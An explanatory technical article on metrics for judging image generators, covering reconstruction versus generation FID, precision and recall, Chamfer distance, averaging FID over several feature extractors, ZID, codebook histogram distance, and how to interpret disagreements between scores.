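Researchers usually score the autoencoder by its reconstruction FID: they encode real images, decode them again and compute the FID between the originals and the results. The FID of newly generated images is then the generation FID. One might expect an autoencoder with a better reconstruction FID to give a better generator, but Zheng and colleagues' results contradict this:

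| Encoder | Reconstruction FID | Generation FID |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | **0.16** | 16.14 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | **4.81** |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 6.69 |
| Stable Diffusion's VAE | 0.62 | 7.13 |

The encoder with the best reconstructions gave the worst generator, a mismatch that predates latent diffusion. On CIFAR-10, Asperti and colleagues found that an ordinary VAE had a reconstruction FID of 27.6 and a generation FID of 96.2. An autoencoder without the VAE's KL penalty had a better reconstruction FID (9.9) but a worse generation FID (108.1).

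The decoder receives different codes in reconstruction and generation. Tolstikhin and colleagues had already noticed this problem with WAEs. Their decoders were trained only on codes of real images, so even slight differences between those codes and draws from the prior could spoil the samples. Asperti and colleagues reduced the problem by fitting a mixture of ten Gaussians to the codes and sampling from that instead of the prior. For the autoencoder without the KL penalty, this lowered the generation FID on CelebA from 230.2 to 45.1. Latent diffusion also samples from a model fitted to the codes, but its model is far more powerful.

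Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*, relate the two FIDs by an inequality. Let $P_e$ be the distribution of encoded real images and $P_g$ that of generated codes, and assume that both are Gaussian. If the decoder followed by Inception can stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$, then

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{gen}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{rec}}}+L\,\sqrt{\mathrm{FD}(P_e,P_g)}$$

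where FD is the Fréchet distance between the codes. The proof goes by way of the reconstructions. The distance from real to generated images is at most the distance from real images to their reconstructions plus the distance from reconstructions to generated images. The second distance is at most $L$ times the distance between the codes. So an excellent reconstruction FID guarantees little if the generated codes are far from the encoded ones. $L$ can be very large for deep networks, so the inequality is better at explaining the mismatch than at predicting its size.

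Zheng and colleagues added noise to the codes while training the decoder, which made it more tolerant. With DINOv2, generation FID improved from 4.81 to 4.28, but reconstruction FID worsened from 0.49 to 0.57. With MAE, generation FID fell by almost half, from 16.14 to 8.38.

### Predicting generation from the autoencoder alone

Training a diffusion model takes a lot of compute, so Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, looked for a way to tell whether an autoencoder suits one without training it. They took 13 public autoencoders and trained diffusion models of two sizes on the codes of almost all of them. Reconstruction FID predicted almost nothing about generation FID (correlations between −0.04 and −0.15). Autoencoders that scored better on LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM, which compare each image directly with its reconstruction, tended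 to give worse generators (correlations between −0.72 and −0.83).

Xu, He and colleagues explain this by how diffusion models make new images, which they take to be partly by interpolating between training examples. An autoencoder reconstructs best when the codes of different images are far apart, but then a point halfway between two codes may decode to nonsense. Their interpolated FID tests the halfway points. For each image with code $z$, find the nearest other code $z'$, decode the midpoint

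$$\hat z=\frac{z+z'}{2}$$

and compute the FID between the decoded midpoints and the real images. Their default version follows a curved path between the codes and picks $z'$ at random from the ten nearest. Its correlation with generation FID was between 0.82 and 0.89.

By the same argument, a WAE could work poorly with a diffusion model, because it reconstructs well partly by letting the codes of different images stay apart. None of the 13 autoencoders was a WAE, so this remains untested.

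Thirteen models are a small sample, and the researchers compared several versions of the score on them. The version with a straight path and a single neighbour had a correlation of about 0.8. The autoencoders also differ in more than reconstruction. Five were trained only for reconstruction, while many of the others used DINO features, which may help generation for other reasons.

*Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) takes a similar approach for generators that build images from sequences of tokens. It perturbs the codes before decoding them, and this "perturbed FID" tracked generation FID more closely than reconstruction FID did, with some outliers.

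Fang and colleagues add noise to the code of a real image, use the trained diffusion model to remove it, decode the result and compute FID. With no noise this is the reconstruction FID, and with pure noise it is the generation FID. At a noise level of 0.8, its rank correlation with generation FID was 0.99, but this is partly because 0.8 is already close to pure noise. The method also requires a finished generator, whose FID researchers could measure directly. It is more useful for improving the decoder. At moderate noise levels, each altered code still belongs to a known real image, so the decoder can learn to turn imperfect codes into that image. Retraining only the decoder on such pairs improved generation for every model size they tried.

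## Which metrics are combined, and what does combining them achieve?

Researchers combine metrics by reporting several scores side by side, splitting quality into parts such as fidelity and diversity, or averaging several distances into one number. We learn more from a combination than from a single score if the combined metrics fail for different reasons. FID, KID and the Inception score all depend on the same network, so they often fail together.

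### Testing metrics on known faults

Xu and colleagues took real CelebA faces and bedroom photographs, introduced one fault at a time and checked whether scores on six metrics got worse. The metrics included the Inception score, FID, MMD, the Wasserstein distance and the Mode Score, a version of the Inception score that also compares the sample's label proportions with those of real images.

The sixth was a nearest-neighbour test. It pools equal numbers of real and generated images and classifies each image as real or generated according to what its nearest neighbour is. If the two distributions match, about half of the classifications are right. If the generated images are exact copies of the real ones, every classification is wrong, because each image's nearest neighbour is its duplicate in the other set. For typical GANs, both real and generated images tended to have generated neighbours,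 so the test was mostly wrong on real images and mostly right on generated ones. Xu and colleagues interpret this as generated images crowding around a few centres.

FID, MMD and the nearest-neighbour test responded correctly to all the faults when they used features from a pretrained network. The Inception score and Mode Score improved as GAN images replaced real bedroom images, and hardly changed when whole clusters of images disappeared. Even the nearest-neighbour test gave misleading results for real images when it used raw pixels, so the choice of features mattered as well as the formula.

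These tests are good at ruling metrics out, but they provide less evidence about which metrics complement each other, because the three that passed used the same features and the faults were large.

### Better than real photographs on two scores

Papers on ImageNet generators often report FID and the Inception score together, but several generators score better than real photographs on both. In tests by Yang and colleagues, validation photographs had an FID of 1.68 and an Inception score of 232.2, while a fine-tuned version of pMF-H, a one-step generator, reached 0.77 and 310.1.

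Yet when people compared grids of nine images from the same class, they chose the photographs more often than pMF-H's images, although pMF-H did best of the three generators in that test.

Part of the explanation is that ImageNet FIDs are computed against the training set. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 0.85 and an Inception score of 331.7 for 50,000 random training photographs. The two studies used different code, but the gap in Inception score is large enough to support the suspicion that Inception classifies the photographs it learned from more confidently than new ones. A generator can therefore beat the validation photographs on both scores by resembling the training set more closely, without looking more realistic.

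### Precision and recall

Precision and recall split the comparison into fidelity and diversity. The usual version, which Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019, works like this:

1. Extract features from $N$ real images $x_i$ and $M$ generated images $y_j$.
2. Draw a ball around each real image that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. A common choice is $k=3$.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie in at least one of these balls.
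4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that lie in at least one of them.

If $R$ is the region covered by the real balls and $S$ the region covered by the generated ones, then

$$\text{Precision}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[y_j\in R],\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_i\in S]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

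Suppose the features are single numbers and $k=1$. The real images are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the generated ones are at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Each real ball has a radius of 1, so together they cover −1 to 4 and precision is 1. The generated balls cover only 0.2 to 1.2. They contain only the real image at 1, so recall is 1/4. The generator makes realistic images but misses most of the variety.

This split is useful when a setting trades fidelity for diversity. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, varied the strength of guidance in DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, for six ImageNet classes. FID was best at a guidance strength of 2 and worse on either side, but it could not distinguish the two causes. With weaker guidance, average recall was 0.75 but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65, so many images were unrealistic. With very strong guidance, precision could still be 0.89 while recall fell to 0.025. Either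 score alone would have made one of these poor guidance strengths look good.

### When the balls are too large

One bad generated image can raise recall. If the generator in the example also produces an image at 6, its nearest generated neighbour is 5.1 away, so its ball runs from 0.9 to 11.1. This ball covers the real images at 1, 2 and 3, and recall rises from 1/4 to 3/4. Precision falls to 3/4 because 6 is outside the balls around the real images. But if the real data also include an outlier at 20, the outlier's ball reaches down to 3 and covers 6, so precision returns to 1.

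In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) criticised this sensitivity to outliers and proposed two replacements, density and coverage. Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image. It doesn't use balls around generated images, so the bad image at 6 cannot inflate it. In the first version of the example, coverage is 1/2 with or without that image.

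Large balls cause another problem in many dimensions. Suppose the real points lie on a sphere with radius 1. The lines from the centre to any two random points are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the points are about $\sqrt{1+1}\approx1.41$ apart, and each real ball has roughly that radius. If the generated points lie on a sphere with radius 0.5, they are about $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$ from every real point, so they all fall inside the real balls. Precision is then 1, although no generated point lies on the real sphere. If the generated sphere has radius 2 instead, precision is 0 and recall is 1.

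In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) included a test of this kind among 14 checks, most of them from earlier papers. They applied the checks to six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics, including precision and recall, density and coverage, and several later variants. Every metric failed many of the checks. The researchers concluded that all current metrics of this type are flawed, and that fixing one fault often leaves others in place.

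The checks used artificial distributions, often with about 1,000 points, and many required a metric to be close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. A metric can fail such a requirement and still rank two generators correctly. Some results were also borderline. When *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reran the benchmark with the original code, seven results changed because the random numbers differed. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence against reading a precision of 0.8 as "80% of the images are realistic" than against using the metrics to compare generators.

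Scores for real photographs are another reason to be cautious about precision and recall. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 for ImageNet validation images, and RAE-XL scored higher on both (0.77 and 0.67). The values also depend heavily on $k$. For one generator, Vashist and colleagues found that precision rose from 0.52 at $k=1$ to 0.78 at $k=3$ and 0.95 at $k=10$.

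### Distances instead of balls

Vashist and colleagues constructed two sets of points in the plane that differ visibly but get perfect scores. The real points are the corners of a pentagon, and the generated ones are the corners of a larger, rotated pentagon plus a point at the centre. With $k=1$, precision, recall and coverage are all 1, which they blame on the balls these metrics draw around points, each reaching to the point's $k$th nearest neighbour. The sets also have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

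Their alternative, Chamfer distance, drops the balls and measures how far away the nearest neighbour is. For generated features $y_j$ and real features $x_i$, the simplest version is

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\|y_j-x_i\|,\qquad \text{Coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j\|x_i-y_j\|$$

Lower is better for both Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage. In the one-dimensional example, the bad image at 6 raises Chamfer-Fidelity from 0.3 to 0.975 and leaves Chamfer-Coverage at 0.925, but it would have tripled recall.

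To test the measure, they changed the mix of images in a sample of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs:

| Change to the sample | FID | Recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
| 100 of the 1,000 classes make up 90% of the images | 26.64 | 0.740 | 11.14 |
| 10,000 photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.000 | 10.53 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.362 | 12.99 |

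Recall improved slightly in the second row, when it should have worsened. In the third row it fell to zero because each photograph's three nearest neighbours were its own copies, so every ball had a radius of 0. Chamfer-Coverage and FID both worsened each time. Chamfer distance is more useful here because it also helps identify the fault. Its fidelity value barely changed, which correctly points to missing variety.

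Another test added noise to encoded photographs and then decoded them. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 as the damage increased, while both Chamfer distances rose. But unlike ordinary generated images, each damaged image had its original in the reference set, which made it easy for the damaged image to fall inside a ball around a real image.

One weakness of Chamfer distance is that a generator can improve its score by producing more images. When the researchers increased a sample of real photographs from 10,000 to 50,000, Chamfer-Coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56. They consider this desirable, but a fair comparison needs equal sample sizes.

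Real photographs do not always get the best value either. With Inception features and 10,000 images, a one-step generator had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 of real photographs. The spheres example may explain why. Points on the smaller sphere are about 1.12 from the nearest real point, while new points from the real sphere are about 1.41 away. Both Chamfer distances would therefore be lower for the smaller sphere than for a perfect generator. The pentagon example does not show this problem because its dimension is low.

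Vashist and colleagues also scored current ImageNet generators with DINOv2 features. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, had similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92), but DiT-XL/2 did much better on both Chamfer distances (58.00 against 76.17 for fidelity, and 53.91 against 62.56 for coverage). This agrees with the human study by Stein and colleagues, in which diffusion models' images often looked more realistic than their FIDs suggested. Vashist and colleagues did not use human raters, so their smaller reversals have less support.

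### Averaging over six feature extractors

A different approach is to keep the Fréchet formula and average over several networks. Raw Fréchet distances are on different scales, so Yang and colleagues divide each by the distance for real validation photographs. For feature extractor $i$,

$$\mathrm{FDr}_i=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})},\qquad \mathrm{FDr}=\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_i$$

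Real validation photographs score exactly 1 by definition. Here are the values for the one-step generator with an FID of 3.31, from which the earlier fine-tuning experiments started, and for the fine-tuned pMF-H:

| | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Share of its total | 2% | 2% | 12% | 17% | 38% | 28% | |
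| Fine-tuned pMF-H | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 5.77 | 1.89 |

The six ratios for the original generator add up to 82.18, so their average, FDr, is 13.70. SigLIP and CLIP account for 54.33 of the total, about two thirds. Both were trained on images paired with text, so the average depends heavily on two similar networks. If the generator's FID matched that of real photographs, FDr would fall by only 0.16, whereas a 10% reduction in the SigLIP ratio would lower it by 0.52.

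A geometric mean would weight a given percentage improvement equally under every extractor, and it can change the ranking. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of the original generator on SigLIP features and another on MAE features. The SigLIP copy has the better FDr, 5.85 against 6.63, but the MAE copy has the better geometric mean, 4.49 against 5.16.

FDr proved useful when Yang and colleagues tried to exploit the Inception metrics. FID and the Inception score both improved despite obvious artefacts in the generator's images, while FDr worsened from 13.70 to 50.66.

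pMF-H's average of 1.89 also fits the human preference for real photographs better than its FID of 0.77 does. But pMF-H trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP features, which supply half of the average. Its ratio under CLIP, which it did not train on, is 5.77. Ratios below 1 also offset larger ones, and counting each of them as exactly 1 would raise the average to 2.16.

Yang and colleagues do not present FDr as a replacement for human judgment. FDr still uses the Gaussian formula, and they expect some visible flaws to go undetected by all six networks.

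### Letting the strongest signal count

An average can hide a severe fault that only one component detects. ZID, the method in *What FID Hides*, lets a single strong signal determine the result.

ZID uses three ways of measuring similarity between images: one based on the rank order of neighbours and two based on Gaussian kernels, one wide and one narrow. For each, it adds up the similarities of all pairs of real images, $U_r$, and of all pairs of generated images, $U_g$. For samples of equal size, it then calculates

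$$W=U_r+U_g,\qquad D=U_r-U_g$$

and compares each with the values that random labels would produce. $W$ is large when the two groups occupy different places. A strongly negative $D$ means that the generated images are too similar to one another, and a strongly positive $D$ means that they are too spread out.

This gives six standardised values $Z_1,\dots,Z_6$. Let $r_1,\dots,r_6$ be the probabilities that a standard Gaussian would be at least that far from zero, sorted from smallest to largest. The score is

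$$S=-\log\min\Big(1,\ \min_i\frac{6\,r_i}{i}\Big)$$

Suppose one $Z$ is 5 and the other five are 0. The average of $-\log r_i$ is about 2.4, the same as if all six $Z$ values were about 1.7. ZID gives 12.6 when one $Z$ is 5 and 2.4 when all six are about 1.7. ZID also shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times to estimate how often such a high score would occur by chance.

Chen tested ZID on eight artificial faults in CIFAR-10 features, using 200 images per sample. ZID detected each fault in at least 70% of trials. Each of the twelve outside metrics in the comparison, including FID, KID, precision and recall, had at least one fault that it detected in 8% of trials or fewer. Combining metrics therefore let ZID detect a wider range of faults, but some outside metrics still beat it on individual ones. KID was best at detecting a shifted average, and FID was best at detecting linear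 dependence.

In a second test, each metric had to decide which of two samples had the more severe version of the same fault. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Fault | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted average | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Reduced variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Nonlinear dependence | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Two clusters with the original mean and covariance | 55% | 59% | 83% |

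FID probably did poorly on reduced variety largely because the samples were small, since less varied features also have less estimation error. With 5,000 generated faces, FID correctly worsened from 5.97 to 57.89 as Chen restricted the generator's noise.

Chen also adjusted the pixels of 512 noise images to match the Inception mean and covariance of real photographs. The noise images had a better (lower) FID than an equally small set of other real photographs, 24.7 against 58.6. KID did not detect the problem either, but the ZID was 17.2 for the noise images and 0.86 for the real ones.

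These tests are broad, but Chen chose which faults to test and how strong to make them, and no human raters took part. The significance test is of little use for ranking generators because it gives a significant result for almost any imperfect one. Even with only 450 images per class, every comparison of BigGAN with real images gave the lowest possible p-value, 0.002.

### Counting image codes

Jia and colleagues replaced the feature vector with a list of codes. Their network turns each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096 and can reconstruct the image from them, so the codes have to retain some of the texture and sharpness that recognition networks discard. The Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD) compares how often each code occurs in real and generated images:

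$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt{h_r}-\sqrt{h_g}\big\|$$

where $h_r$ and $h_g$ are the two lists of frequencies. The result lies between 0 and 1. With only two codes, frequencies of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) are 0.32 apart. CHD averages this value with the same distance for pairs of neighbouring codes, which is sensitive to how the parts of an image fit together.

The main test was agreement with human ratings of text-to-image models. On a set of six models, CHD had a rank correlation of 0.829 with the ratings and FID had 0.771, which is the smallest difference possible with six models. On a second set, with nine models and real images, the difference was larger, with 0.867 for CHD and 0.648 for FID. CHD also stabilized with about 1,000 images, whereas FID needed more than 10,000.

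Jia and colleagues built a second score, CMMS, for single images. They damaged the codes and pixels of ImageNet photographs by known amounts and trained a small network to estimate the remaining quality. CMMS agreed with the human ratings much better than CHD did on the first set (0.943) and slightly better on the second (0.872). Because it scores each image separately, it cannot detect missing variety. The human ratings also measured quality rather than variety, so they do not show whether CHD can detect missing variety.

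### When does another score help?

Suppose $m$ scores are on the same scale, each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)$$

With six independent scores, this is about $0.17\,\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.9, it is $0.92\,\sigma^2$, so six scores are hardly better than one.

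Real metrics do not fit this formula exactly, but the experiments follow the same pattern. Adding KID to FID did not expose Chen's noise images, because both metrics used Inception features, which the images matched. Adding the Inception score did not expose the images in Yang and colleagues' stress test, but using features from other networks did.

Removing ZID's components one at a time gives a more direct test of what each contributes. With all of them, ZID detected faults in 81.6% of trials on average. Without the rank-based component, the average fell to 49.2%. Without the narrow kernel, it stayed at 81.6%, but detection of nonlinear dependence fell from 98% to 86%. A component can therefore be worth keeping for one fault even if it doesn't improve the average.

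Besides features, scores can share generated images and a reference set. If they use the same generated images, an unlucky sample affects all of them. If they use the same reference set, they can all penalise a generator for differing from photographs that are a poor standard for the task. An extra score is most useful if it changes the part of the evaluation that is in doubt.

### Which question does each score answer?

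| Score | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inception score | Are the images easy to classify, and do they cover many classes? | A classifier with suitable labels; no real images for the calculation |
| FID | Do Inception features have the same mean and covariance in both sets? | A pretrained network, real images and usually 50,000 generated images |
| FDr | How does the Fréchet distance compare with that of real photographs in several feature spaces? | Six pretrained networks, training images and validation images |
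| Precision and recall | Are generated images close to real ones, and real images close to generated ones? | A pretrained network, a choice of $k$ and equal sample sizes |
| Wasserstein distance on pixels | How far must the pixel values move to turn one set into the other? | No labels or pretrained network, but very large samples and much computation |
| Neural-net distance | Can a new critic find a difference? | No labels or pretrained network, but held-out images, a training run per score and possibly millions of generated images |
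| Search for copies | Does the generator reproduce training images? | The training set and a suitable measure of similarity |
| Human ratings | Do individual images look realistic? | Participants and a clear task; small samples cannot reveal missing variety |

### How to read a disagreement

A disagreement means something only if the gap is larger than the variation between samples and training runs, and if both generators went through the same code with the same reference set. After that, the pattern often suggests a cause:

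| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| FID improves, but distances in other feature spaces worsen | The generator matches details specific to Inception | A network that the generator did not train on, then human raters |
| Precision rises and recall falls | Stronger guidance or truncation has reduced variety | Compare both generators over a range of settings |
| The Inception score rises and FID worsens | Images are easier to classify but less varied or less like the reference set | Recall and variety within each class |
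| The pixel-based Wasserstein distance improves and FID worsens | Blur | Look at the images and measure sharpness |
| FID is good, but a critic with held-out images finds a large difference | Copying, or a critic that favours another training method | Search for copies and try another critic architecture |
| People prefer the images, but FID worsens | The reference set differs from what people like, or variety has fallen | Another reference set and a separate measure of diversity |

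Two current one-step generators, Drifting-L and iMF-XL, illustrate the first pattern. In Vashist and colleagues' benchmark, Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL (1.24 against 1.48), but both of its Chamfer distances are worse. Yang and colleagues' evaluation also gives Drifting-L the better FID (1.53 against 1.82), but iMF-XL does better with all five other feature extractors.

The five extractors are not independent, but they include a convolutional network, one trained to fill in missing parts of images, and two trained with text. The Chamfer distances also use DINOv2, one of the five. Drifting-L's better result with Inception is therefore more likely to reflect something specific to Inception than a real advantage. Neither study had people compare the two generators' images directly, which would be the best way to find out which look more realistic.
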